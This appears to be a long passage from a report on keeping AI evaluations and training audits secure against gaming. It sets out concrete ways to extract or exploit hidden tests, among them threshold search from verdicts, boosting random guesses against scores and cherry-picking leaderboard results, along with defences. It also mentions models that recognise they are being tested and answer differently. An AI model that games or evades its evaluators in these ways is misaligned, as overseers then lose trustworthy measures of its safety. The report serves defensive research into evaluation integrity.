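Besides looking for natural traces of a leak, an inspector can add its own to the test material in advance. The simplest is a marker string, or canary, which is a long random code placed in every file that contains test questions. Honest developers can search their training data for the code and remove any file that has it. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on one of the files. OpenAI recommends that developers filter strictly for canaries and that test-makers put published datasets behind a password. But the code only helps while it stays with the questions. It is lost when somebody copies a question into a forum post, and it never reaches the developer's logs if the inspector sends only the questions.

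A watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the question's wording. Suppose an inspector writes two equally natural versions of each of 200 questions and tosses a coin to decide which to use. A model that has seen neither version should give the used version the higher probability in about 100 cases, and 95% of the time the number will be between 86 and 114. Chance would produce a count of 130 or more less than once in 50,000 tries. The inspector can also give different combinations of wordings to different contractors and developers to work out which copy leaked. The inspector needs access to the model's probabilities, and the method fails if somebody rewrites the questions before training on them.

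Statistical tests can also check whether a model has memorised the order of the questions in a file. Schaeffer and colleagues list reordering among the approaches from earlier work. The inspector can compare the probability the model gives to the original order with the probabilities it gives to 99 random shuffles. If the original order is arbitrary and the file hasn't leaked, the chance that the original gets the highest probability of all 100 is 1%. The test is unreliable if the order isn't arbitrary, because a model may give a higher probability to a list that runs from easy to hard even if it has never seen the file. The test is also of little use for detecting leaks through logging, since the developer's records may store each question separately.

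GPT-5.2 solved 31 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which was good evidence of contamination. One of these tasks required a setting that its description did not mention, and the model's reasoning included the correct version of the software that had introduced the setting.

An inspector could plant such items on purpose, for example by asking about a fictional experiment and recording an invented six-digit number as the answer. A model that produces the number has seen the answer key. Accidental errors in an answer key can serve the same purpose, and they are common. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A model that repeats a wrong answer from the old key is worth investigating, though it may have made the same mistake as the author.

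### Comparing exposed and held-out questions

All of these methods show whether a model has seen the test. A comparison of scores shows whether that helped. If a leak raised the score, the model should do better on questions the developer had than on similar questions it did not have. Epoch has published this comparison for two OpenAI models:

| Model and problems | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score on held-out problems |
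|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

The ten-point gap in the top row looks suspicious. To see whether it could be chance, treat each set of problems as a random sample from a larger supply of similar ones. The gap and its 95% margin of error are then

$$(0.52-0.42)\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.52\times0.48}{237}+\frac{0.42\times0.58}{53}}\;=\;0.10\pm0.15.$$

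The model's true score could be anywhere from 25 points higher on the exposed problems to 5 points higher on the held-out ones. Epoch likewise reports that the difference is not statistically significant. A leak is still possible, because one that raised the score on the exposed problems by 10 or even 20 points would also fit the data.

Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 53 held-out problems. Even if OpenAI had the solutions to a million other problems, the margin of error would still be 13 points. With 237 problems in each group, it would be 9 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true ten-point gap, an inspector would need about 390 problems in each group, but FrontierMath now has only 338 in total.

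On Tier 4, however, both models did much better on the problems OpenAI did not have, which a leak would not cause. The most likely reason is that the held-out problems are easier. If so, the difference in difficulty could also hide a real leak. An inspector can avoid this by choosing the held-out problems at random before anyone sees them. It can also give both sets to models from developers who had access to neither. If those models show the same gap, it comes from the problems themselves.

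The comparison could also understate a leak in Tiers 1–3, because OpenAI had the questions for the held-out problems too. A developer in its position could have hired mathematicians to solve them, which would have exposed both sets.

A leak also differs from a model recognizing that it is being tested, which can change its answers to both exposed and held-out questions.

### Replacing exposed questions

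Any inspector who uses a developer's interface has to choose between finding leaks and preventing them. Reserve questions are the best way to check for a leak, but each check uses some of them up. For example, an inspector with 1,000 questions who normally uses 200 per inspection has enough for five inspections. A single check capable of finding a ten-point gap would use about 390 reserve questions, nearly two inspections' worth.

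It therefore makes sense to start with methods that use no new questions, such as looking for canaries or testing for preferred wordings, and to use the reserved questions only if those methods find signs of a leak. This requires a record of which people and which companies' machines have handled each question. Without that record, the inspector cannot tell which questions to withdraw after a leak or which are still fit for comparison.

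Rewording an exposed question takes much less work than writing a new one. In the experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, rewording removed the whole benefit of the leak, but those models were too small to do more than reproduce memorized text. A more capable model might learn the method from a leaked solution and apply it to the reworded question, so for frontier models rewording is better as a temporary fix than as a substitute for new questions.

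An inspector can check that new questions are about as hard as the old ones by running both sets on its own computers, using several open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download. This doesn't expose any of the questions. Open-weight models are some months behind the leading proprietary ones, so the check is less informative about the hardest questions.

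## What scores and verdicts reveal about a hidden test

A test's results can also reveal information about it. Even if the developer never sees the questions or a detector's settings, it usually learns whether it passed, and if it can retry, it can use each result to plan the next attempt.

### Finding a threshold from pass-or-fail answers

Suppose a detector scores every training run and raises an alarm if the score is above a secret threshold, which could be at any of 1,024 settings. The developer can vary its behaviour to produce any score it likes, and it starts with one in the middle of the range. If the alarm goes off, the threshold is in the lower half; otherwise it is in the upper half. Repeating this on the remaining half halves the number of possible settings each time, so the developer can find the threshold in ten runs.

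About half of those attempts would set off an alarm, and each alarm may bring a penalty. A cautious developer can trade more attempts for fewer alarms. With $q$ attempts and at most $f$ alarms, the number of settings it can tell apart is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{f}\binom{q}{j},$$

which is also the number of different sequences of results it could receive. To find one setting among 1,024, it needs 19 attempts if it can afford three alarms, 45 if it can afford two, and 1,023 if it can afford only one. In the last case it has to creep up on the threshold one step at a time. Penalties therefore protect a threshold well, as long as the developer cannot run the detector privately. Noise in the readings helps too, because the developer has to repeat its attempts near the threshold.

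### Combining the scores of random guesses

Scores reveal much more than verdicts. Suppose an inspector has 10,000 requests, each with a hidden label for whether a safe model should refuse it, and reports the accuracy of every model the developer submits. With 400 scores, the developer can build a model that is about 56% accurate on this test without understanding any of the requests.

The developer submits $k$ models that answer yes or no at random to the $n$ requests. Each gets about half of them right, but chance moves its score a little above or below 50%. The standard deviation of the score is $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, and the average distance from 50% is

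$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}}.$$

If a model scored below 50%, the developer reverses all its answers, which moves the score the same distance above 50%. The developer now has $k$ sets of answers that are each slightly better than chance, at about 50.4% correct if the test has 10,000 requests.

The developer then takes a majority vote on each request. On average, the number of correct votes exceeds half of $k$ by $k/\sqrt{2\pi n}$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k}/2$. Dividing the first by the second gives $\sqrt{2k/(\pi n)}$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that the majority is right is

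$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right)\approx\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

when $k$ is much smaller than $n$. For 400 scores and 10,000 requests, this comes to 56.4%.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a version that discards the low-scoring guesses instead of reversing them, and proves that the gain still grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$. In a simulation in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), 1,000 scores on 1,000 items raised the reported accuracy from 50% to 80%. The formula gives 79% before the final approximation.

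Hiding the questions does not prevent this. Each model can compute its random answer from the text of the request, so it always answers the same request the same way. The final model can then repeat those computations and take the vote. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, point out that such attacks need no access to the test items. They would therefore work on a test inside a secure enclave that reports exact scores.

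The final model has learned nothing that helps it on other data. Blum and Hardt simulated a test with 12,000 labels but used only 4,000 to calculate the scores. The combined answers did well on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

A real developer would start from a working model and use its attempts on the requests that model handles poorly. Suppose the model is right about 8,000 requests and can only guess at the other 2,000, getting half of them right, so its honest score is 90%. After seeing 400 scores, the developer could get about 64% of the difficult requests right and report 92.8%, enough to pass a test with a 92% pass mark.

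Questions with more possible answers are harder to exploit. Feldman and colleagues proved that the number of scores needed for a given gain grows at least in proportion to the number of possible answers. They also tried to exploit ImageNet, where a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Starting from a model with about 75% accuracy, their best method gained only about three percentage points from 5,000 scores on 50,000 photographs.

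Developers who are not trying to cheat learn much less about a hidden test from their scores. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website. The scores the teams saw differed from their scores on hidden data by no more than chance would produce. Still, the information revealed through honest use accumulates. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that by 2024 developers had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private ARC puzzles, and that the organisers acknowledged the risk.

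### Reporting only real improvements

In Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, the inspector chooses a step size, such as two percentage points. If a new model beats the developer's previous best by more than the step, the inspector reports the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. Random guesses rarely beat the previous best by that much, so the developer learns almost nothing from them.

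The proof counts the possible histories. With steps of two points the reported score can rise at most about 50 times, and a list of when it rose and to what value describes everything the developer has learned. The number of models it could have built from that information is limited, and the ordinary statistics of sampling can cover them all at once. With a suitable step, the reported best score differs from the true best score by at most about

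$$C\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

with high probability, where $C$ is a constant. This holds whatever strategy the developer uses. The number of attempts $k$ appears only inside a logarithm, so extra attempts hardly help. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$.

For tests of realistic size, the guarantee is loose. With 10,000 items and the best choice of step, the theorem limits the error to about 16 points after 400 attempts, with 95% probability. The random guesses described above would gain only six points from exact scores. The Ladder's advantage is that its limit rises to just 19 points after a million attempts. In simulations, it also did far better than the theorem guarantees, with only a small bias in the reported scores.

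A developer can get around the Ladder by using many accounts, each with its own previous best. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* notes that with 1,000 accounts, the developer would learn as much as if the inspector reported every score. An AI company might do the same through subsidiaries, or by sharing results with other companies. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version that compares each new model with everyone's results.

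### Confirming the developer's own estimate

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a "reusable holdout", which assumes that the developer has its own practice data, drawn in the same way as the hidden data. When the developer submits a model, the inspector compares its practice score with its hidden score. If the two differ by less than a tolerance with random noise added, the inspector only confirms the practice score. If they differ by more, the inspector corrects it by reporting the hidden score with noise added. After a fixed number of these corrections, the inspector stops answering.

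An honest developer with a good practice set can ask many questions without using up the budget. In one experiment, a simulated analyst looked for patterns in 10,000 examples of pure noise, choosing variables that seemed useful in both the practice data and the hidden data. With ordinary scores, accuracy on the hidden data appeared to be over 63%, although the true figure was 50%. The reusable holdout prevented this error and, in a second experiment, still let the analyst find real patterns.

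The guarantee covers $m$ submissions and a budget of $B$ corrections. With probability $1-\beta$, every answer is within $\tau$ of the truth, as long as fewer than $B$ practice scores have been wrong by more than $\tau/2$ and the number of hidden items is at least of the order of

$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\,\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau}\right)}\right\}.$$

The number of submissions can therefore grow exponentially with the number of hidden items. But the constants in the proof are so large that, for 400 submissions, ten corrections and answers within ten points of the truth, it requires about 16 million hidden items at 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiments. These worked, but the theorem does not cover them.

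The practice score can come from anywhere, so a developer could declare the score it expects and ask the inspector to confirm it. This would suit an inspection well, because a developer that knows its model would get a useful answer, while one trying to extract information about the test would soon run out of corrections.

For small tests, a simpler argument in the same paper gives more useful numbers. Ten pass-or-fail verdicts have only 1,024 possible sequences, so they can lead the developer to at most 1,024 different models for its eleventh attempt. The chance that a bad model passes is therefore at most 1,024 times the chance for a model chosen without feedback. Suppose the pass mark is 80% and the model's true score is 70%. On 1,000 randomly chosen questions, a model chosen without feedback would pass at most twice in a billion tries, so ten verdicts raise the limit to about two in a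 million. With 200 questions, the limit without feedback is already 1.8%, and multiplying it by 1,024 gives a figure above 100%, which guarantees nothing.

If the developer had received ten exact scores on the 1,000 questions, about $10^{30}$ sequences of scores would be possible, and the guarantee would disappear for the larger test too. If the inspector instead gave verdicts but stopped after a second failure, only 56 sequences would be possible.

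### Choosing the best of many attempts

A developer can also benefit from repeated scores without any mathematics, by testing many models and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by asking users to compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Companies could test unreleased models privately and leave the weaker results unpublished.

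Singh and colleagues counted 27 private models that Meta tested in early 2025, before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's leaderboard for images. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that one company tested 27 variants before making a single model public, which ranked second.

The best of several noisy scores is too high on average, even if all the models are equally good. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena, the company that runs the site, replied that the margins of error overlapped and the difference was noise. That is true, but a developer exploits that noise when it picks the best score. If the margins of about 20 points are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would on average appear about 20 points better than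 it was.

Arena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It objected that a larger figure in the study came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation between models. It also argued that private testing helps companies find models that really are better, and denied favouring large companies. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

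The two sides agree more about the remedy. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit each company to perhaps three private models at a time. Arena still allows several, but its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated in April 2026, treats a rating as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after its release. New votes remove the bias because the developer did not use them to choose the model. A hidden test with fixed questions lacks this correction, because rerunning the model on the same questions mostly reproduces the lucky score.

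### When a verdict gives away the checker's key

Cryptographers faced a similar problem when designing ways for a weak computer to check work done by a powerful one. The weak computer (the client) asks the powerful one (the worker) to calculate $F(x)$, and keeps a secret key that helps it recognise a false answer. Chung, Kalai and Vadhan (2010), in *Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, warn that a scheme by Gennaro, Gentry and Parno is secure only while a cheating worker does not learn that the client has rejected an answer. The client must either keep its verdicts secret or repeat a computationally heavy setup after every rejection.

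A much simpler scheme in the same paper shows the danger. The client calculates $F(r)$ in advance for a random input $r$. It later sends the worker both $r$ and the real input $x$, in random order, and accepts the results only if the answer for $r$ is correct. A worker who falsifies one answer has an even chance of being caught. But if the client accepts, the worker learns that the other input was $r$. If the client uses $r$ again, the worker can answer it correctly and falsify the rest. The full scheme encrypts the inputs, so the worker cannot recognise $r$ directly, but repeated verdicts can still reveal enough about the key for the worker to cheat.

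An inspector who plants questions with known answers can also reveal them through verdicts. Suppose one of 1,024 questions is planted and the inspector keeps using it. The developer can falsify its answers to half the questions, see whether the inspector objects, and then repeat the test on whichever half contains the planted question. Ten verdicts are enough to find it. The inspector should therefore replace planted questions after every inspection, even one that raises no alarm, because the developer also learns from the lack of an objection which answers it can safely falsify.

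Later schemes removed the need to hide verdicts. Chung and colleagues greatly reduced the client's setup work by having a worker help, so the client could create a new key after each rejection. A second version also avoids the wait for the new key if rejections are not too frequent. Goldwasser, Lin and Rubinstein (2011), in *Delegation of Computation without Rejection Problem from Designated Verifier CS-Proofs*, kept the secret key in a scheme that stays secure even if the worker learns every past verdict, but the proof relies on a new and stronger cryptographic assumption. Paneth and Rothblum (2014), in *Publicly Verifiable Non-Interactive Arguments for Delegating Computation*, removed the secret key, so anyone can check the work and there is no key for verdicts to reveal. All these schemes check whether a worker performed a stated computation correctly. An inspector could use them to confirm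 that a model produced certain answers, but not to decide whether the answers are safe.

### What the remedies cost an honest developer

The easiest remedy for the inspector is to report coarser results, but rounding scores does little unless it is severe. Blum and Hardt's attack still works when scores are off by up to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is one percentage point for a test of 10,000 items. Reporting only pass or fail is much safer. If the pass mark is 80%, random guesses that score around 50% would all fail, and the developer would learn nothing from them. A developer whose model is right at the pass mark could still learn by making small changes and seeing whether the verdict changes.

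An honest developer that fails such a test doesn't know whether it fell short by one question or a thousand, or what kind of question it got wrong. Separate scores for each topic would help it most, but they would also reveal the most about the test. If the inspector divided the 10,000 requests into ten topics and reported a score for each, 400 attempts at random guessing would bring the developer's score to about 70% instead of 56%, because each topic score would cover only 1,000 labels. Under the Ladder, a developer can't tell whether its latest change helped slightly or did serious damage, because it sees the same number in both cases.

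Limiting the number of attempts protects the test without making the results vaguer. An inspector with 10,000 yes-or-no items could report exact scores for about ten attempts while keeping the gain from random guessing to about one point. This may be enough for a few major releases a year, but not for a developer that wants to test every repair. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes the number of attempts that is safe in general as an open question, but suggests that an organiser using the Ladder or a noisier variant might allow 30 or 300 attempts instead of three. The inspector should count attempts by all developers together if they might share their results.

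Delaying verdicts works well against a threshold search, because each attempt depends on the result of the last one. A developer that must choose ten settings before hearing any results can divide the range into only 11 parts instead of 1,024. Delay does not stop a developer from combining random guesses, because it can choose them all in advance. To prevent that, the inspector would have to withhold every score until the developer has submitted its final model. Delay can harm other people if a dangerous model remains in use, and an inspector that steps in early reveals the verdict. The inspector could also reveal less by giving one verdict for a group, such as whether all five of a developer's models passed, but an honest developer would not know which of the five to repair.

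Fresh questions avoid most of these compromises. Kaggle uses one part of the hidden data to calculate the scores that competitors see and another to decide the final ranking. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and turning the old one into practice material after each round. An inspector could likewise give detailed feedback on one set and use a reserve set once for the verdict. The developer would then know what to fix, but whatever it learned about the particular labels in the feedback set would not help it on the reserve set.

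The inspector has to pay for the extra questions, and the developer has to accept that a model good enough to pass will sometimes fail by chance. With 1,000 fresh questions and an 80% pass mark, a model whose true score is 82% would fail about 5% of the time. A retest would need another 1,000 fresh questions, because repeating the first set would let the developer use what it had learned from failing.

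## Choosing what to check after the developer has committed

If an inspector randomly chooses what to check after the developer has committed to its records, the inspector may need to keep the choice secret for only a few minutes.

Suppose a developer spends several weeks training a model, then divides the record of the run into 10,000 parts. Each part contains the data used in one stretch of training, the weights at its start and end, and the logs. The developer sends the inspector a commitment to all the parts. After receiving the commitment, the inspector draws 300 parts at random. The developer reveals those parts, and the inspector checks them against the commitment, repeats the computation and compares the results.

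The developer can commit to the whole record with a single short fingerprint. It fingerprints every part, then fingerprints those fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until only one is left. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) explains that this structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the developer open one part and prove that it belongs to the commitment without revealing the others. For a record of a million parts, the proof needs only 20 extra fingerprints.

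Repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same weights, because different chips add and round numbers in different orders. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how much honest repetitions differed across ten types of GPU and set the permitted difference from the result, with a safety margin. Their method is meant for a customer who pays another company to train a model and wants proof that it did the work. The company knows the rules and the permitted difference in advance, but not which stretches of training the checkers will repeat. In the experiments, an evader with this knowledge kept its changes small enough to pass, but never changed the model's behaviour as it wanted.

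### How many checks are enough

If a fraction $f$ of the record is false, one random check misses the falsification with probability $1-f$, and $k$ checks all miss it with probability $(1-f)^k$. The chance of finding it is therefore

$$P = 1-(1-f)^k.$$

If 1% of the record is false, an inspector who makes 300 checks has a 95% chance of finding the falsification, whether the record has ten thousand parts or ten million. For the same chance, the inspector needs 29 checks if 10% is false and 2,995 if 0.1% is false. The number of checks needed is roughly $3/f$, where $f$ is the fraction of the record that is false.

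The inspector can publish both the formula and the number of checks, because the developer still has to guess which parts will be checked. A developer who learned the 300 positions before committing would falsify only the other parts, and $P$ would be zero.

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) compared the formula with experiments on small models of up to about 500,000 parameters. The simulated forgers did not know which parts would be checked. When 10% of a run was fabricated, the formula predicted that at most 35% of forgeries would pass ten checks, and 31 to 49% did, depending on the type of model. When 30% was fabricated, 2 to 4% passed, against a prediction of 3%. The 49% result was mostly bad luck, as none of the ten checks landed on a fabricated part in 21 of the 22 forgeries that passed.

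The remaining forgery passed because the check landed on a partly genuine stretch and the permitted difference was too large for the check to expose it. The formula assumes that checking a false part always reveals it. If checking a false part revealed it only half the time, 300 checks would find a 1% falsification 78% of the time, and the inspector would need about 600 to get back to 95%.

More checks also mean more chances to accuse an honest developer. When Su and colleagues reused one permitted difference across different data, model settings and chips, honest stretches failed 0.055% of the time on average and 1.1% in the worst case. If failures are independent, 300 checks would produce at least one failure in 15% of honest runs at the average rate and 96% at the worst-case rate. After a single failure, an inspector should therefore repeat that stretch on other hardware before accusing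 anybody.

Random checks are also poor at finding a single small change. If one of 10,000 parts is false, 300 checks have a 3% chance of finding it. That may be acceptable when the rule limits the total amount of training, since a large violation requires many false parts, but not when a few altered steps could plant a hidden behaviour in the model.

### Keeping both sides from steering the draw

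A developer has reason to worry about letting the inspector make the draw, because the inspector could claim to choose at random while picking the parts with the most valuable trade secrets. But if the draw is computed from the developer's own commitment, the developer can work out the result before sending it. The developer could keep changing some meaningless detail of the record, which changes the fingerprint, until the draw missed every false part. With 1% of the record false, about one draw in 20 would do so. Baker and colleagues point out a similar weakness in letting fingerprints decide which data a developer has to store.

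One solution is to combine the developer's commitment with a random value that nobody can know until later, such as the fingerprint of the next block on a public blockchain. The inspector and developer can also produce the random value themselves, using Manuel Blum's 1981 method for tossing a coin by telephone. The inspector picks a random number and sends the developer a commitment to it. The developer replies with another random number. The inspector then opens its commitment, and a public program turns the sum of the two numbers into a list of 300 parts to check.

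The developer chose its number without knowing the inspector's, and the inspector could not change its number after seeing the developer's, so the sum is unpredictable if at least one of them chose at random. The numbers have to be long, because the developer could recover a short one by fingerprinting every possible number. The inspector learns the result first and might refuse to open its number if it disliked the draw. To discourage this, the rules can make an inspector who refuses forfeit the inspection.

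Nguyen and colleagues propose that the developer commit at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data), keep the parts the inspector draws for checking and delete the rest. This cuts storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But if the inspector fixes the total at ten checks and announces them during training, the developer knows after the tenth that nobody will check the rest of the run. The inspector can avoid this by drawing only after the whole run is committed, but this loses the storage saving. It could instead give every part the same independent chance of being checked, so that the developer cannot use past draws to predict future ones.

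### Announcing the odds

Game theorists began to study inspections in the 1960s, when governments were negotiating over nuclear tests. Their models explain why an inspector may want to publish how often it will inspect, but not when.

Suppose a developer gains \$10 million from a violation that the inspector misses and loses \$40 million if caught. An inspection costs \$1 million and always catches a violation in time to prevent harm, while a missed violation does \$100 million of damage. The developer would always cheat if the inspector never inspected, but would comply if it always did, so the inspections would waste money. With no announcement, the stable outcome is that the inspector inspects 20% of the time and the developer cheats 1% of the time, because neither side can then do better by changing its behaviour. The inspector's average loss, including the damage, is \$1 million.

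If the inspector publicly commits to inspecting 21% of the time, cheating would cost the developer \$0.5 million on average. The developer therefore complies, and the inspector's average cost falls to \$210,000. The mathematician Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector can gain from announcing its strategy in this way. The inspector would lose this gain if it also announced the result of each random draw, because the developer could cheat whenever no inspection was due.

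The developer has to believe the announcement, but an inspector who expects compliance will be tempted to skip the inspection and save the \$1 million. If a joint coin toss decides whether to inspect, both sides can see that the inspector is keeping to the announced odds.

Su and colleagues work out how large a penalty has to be when the inspection can also fail an honest developer. The developer receives a payment $R$ if it passes and loses a deposit $L$ if it fails. Cheating saves it $S$ in training costs and brings some other benefit $V$ if nobody notices. If the chance of failing is $p$ for a cheat and $\eta$ for an honest developer, honesty pays better when

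$$(p-\eta)(R+L) > S+(1-p)V.$$

Suppose the payment is \$10 million, the saving from cheating is \$4 million, the other benefit of cheating ($V$) is \$2 million, and the false-alarm rate is 0.5%. If the checks catch half of all cheats, a deposit of just over \$0.1 million is enough to deter cheating. If they catch only 10%, the deposit has to exceed \$51 million. For a state seeking a military advantage, $V$ may be larger than any penalty others could impose, in which case the inspector would have to rely on a high chance of detection.

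### Applying the method to AI training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes random checks to enforce rules on large training runs. Each AI chip would pause at random moments and store a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. A developer who doesn't know when this will happen cannot swap in innocent weights just beforehand. The developer would also have to report fingerprints of the data, settings and intermediate weights that it says led to the fingerprinted weights. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips to read the stored fingerprints and look for signs of tampering.

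The same formula gives the number of visits needed. Suppose a developer with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips continues a run for $9.9\times10^{24}$ operations beyond a legal limit, spread over a year to keep the number of chips small. The extra computation needs about 314 chips, or 0.314% of the developer's stock. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of having taken at least one in the past 30 days. Checking a randomly chosen chip therefore has a 0.298% chance of exposing the run, and 771 visits a year are enough for a 90% chance of catching it. For a run about 13 times as large, 60 visits would be enough.

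A snapshot is useful only if the inspector can check the training history the developer gives for it. Shavit suggested repeating selected stretches of training on a computing cluster that both sides trust, but left open how to stop a developer from inventing a false history that ends in the same weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) offered a partial answer in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. Their method requires the developer to derive its random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, from a fingerprint of the training data. Changing one character of the data changes the whole order, so the developer cannot finish a forbidden run and then search for innocent data that would have produced the same model.

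Choi and colleagues also found that a model briefly fits the data it has just seen better than other data. An inspector can check for this in every stretch of the run using only 1% of the data. Together with the check on the seed, this takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. The check does not detect extra data that the developer never declared, because the inspector has nothing to test for. Repeating a stretch of training detects such data even when it makes up only 5% of that stretch, but the inspector has to pick the right stretch. A developer who adds a modest amount to a few stretches would probably escape detection.

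Current treaty proposals build on this work. Scher and Thiergart describe a data centre that keeps a register of everything its chips do. Inspectors repeat some of the declared work in a facility that both sides trust, then check that the chip-hours still unaccounted for are too few for a violation. Scher and Thiergart expect the trusted facility to be hard to build. Baker and colleagues extend the method to scientific simulations and to finished models, for which the inspector would rerun a random sample of prompts.

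Baker and colleagues also warn that random checks are unlikely to find where a developer has joined the records of two runs, because only one part may be false. They recommend adding tests that take little computation and can be run on every part, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. Su and colleagues require each part to start from the exact committed state in which the previous one ended, so a join cannot fall between two parts.

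### Verifying a nuclear warhead without seeing its design

Arms-control inspectors may one day have to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real warhead without learning its design, which the country that owns it must keep secret. One approach is to check agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. In a 2012 conference paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston object that once the thresholds are agreed, the country knows exactly which deceptions will pass. They propose comparing the object with a reference warhead already known to be genuine.

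An example with marbles illustrates the idea. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that both hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles in them. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob checks that the totals match.

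Suppose Alice is lying, and her bags hold 70 and 60 marbles. She could put 500 marbles in one bucket and 510 in the other, so that both totals come to 570. But Bob will discover the uneven pair unless it is the one he leaves uncounted, which has a 10% chance of happening. If Alice knew his choice in advance, she would succeed every time.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014) describes the version for warheads, which uses neutron detectors instead of buckets. Neutrons pass through an object and make an image on an array of detectors, much as in an X-ray. The owner secretly preloads each array with the negative of the reference warhead's image, so that the preload and the new neutrons add up to the same total at every detector.

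Suppose the total for each detector is 5,000, and the reference warhead lets 3,200 neutrons through to one of them. The owner preloads that detector with 1,800. After the measurement, every detector reads about 5,000, so the inspector learns nothing about the design. If a fake lets 3,600 neutrons through to that detector, the reading is 5,400. Random variation in a count of 5,000 is about 71, so the inspector can easily detect the extra 400.

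The owner could try to hide the fake by preloading its array with 1,400. To prevent this, the inspector chooses at random which array goes on which object. If the altered array goes on the reference warhead, it reads 4,600 and exposes the deception. The owner has an even chance of escaping each round, and about a 3% chance of escaping all five. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 50% after the first round and 95% after the fifth.

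The inspector has to keep only the random choice secret and can share the detector design, the number of rounds and the correct readings with the owner. In simulations from 2012 that used a simplified model of a warhead's core, a related method detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium and the replacement of plutonium with lead. The protocol shows only that two objects match, so the inspector needs another way to confirm that the reference warhead is genuine.

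### Testing stored evidence years later

An inspector can also have a developer commit to evidence now and examine it later with methods that don't exist yet. The International Olympic Committee (IOC), for example, keeps athletes' samples for up to ten years and retests some of them as detection methods improve. By the mid-2010s, laboratories could detect traces of some steroids weeks after an athlete had taken them, while older tests had worked only for days. Retesting stored samples could therefore catch athletes who had timed their doping to pass the older tests.

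In 2016 the IOC announced the first results of a new round of retests. It had retested 454 samples from the 2008 Beijing Games, and 31 athletes tested positive. Another 23 tested positive among 265 samples from the 2012 London Games. Tests at the time of the London Games had caught nine athletes. By the end of the London retests in 2022, the International Testing Agency had counted 73 further violations, and athletes had lost 31 medals as a result. The IOC had chosen many of the samples because it suspected the athletes or expected them to compete again, so these figures do not measure how common doping was.

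Shavit notes that a developer would similarly have to commit to its training record without knowing which tests inspectors will use. Baker and colleagues suggest saving programs until methods for checking code and data have improved, which might deter a developer even if it knows that today's methods are unreliable. These later methods also could not leak to the developer before it commits, because they would not exist yet.

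The stored evidence has to survive unchanged. At the 2014 Winter Games in Sochi, Russian agents opened supposedly tamper-proof bottles and replaced the urine inside. A digital commitment gives better protection, because someone who reached the stored files could destroy them but could not replace them unnoticed. Some records are cheap to store, and Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping users' text inputs for a month adds about 0.01% to the cost of processing them. But each copy of a large model's weights can take up terabytes, so a developer might commit to all the copies and then keep only a random sample.

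Later testing cannot undo harm. An athlete can hand back a medal after eight years, but a dangerous model may have spread around the world by then. The developer's managers may also worry less about a penalty that would fall on their successors.

### What a random draw cannot check

The sampling formula applies only to the record that the developer committed to. If the developer trained a model in a secret data centre, no number of checks on the declared record will find it. This is why Shavit's scheme depends on a complete register of chips. But some chips would be exempt at first, because nobody has a reliable way to tell large-scale AI training from other heavy computing.

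Repeating a computation shows that the developer did what it declared, but not what the resulting model can do. To find that out, the inspector still needs written questions. Drawing them at random from a large bank makes the bank last longer, but the inspector still needs a reserve set.

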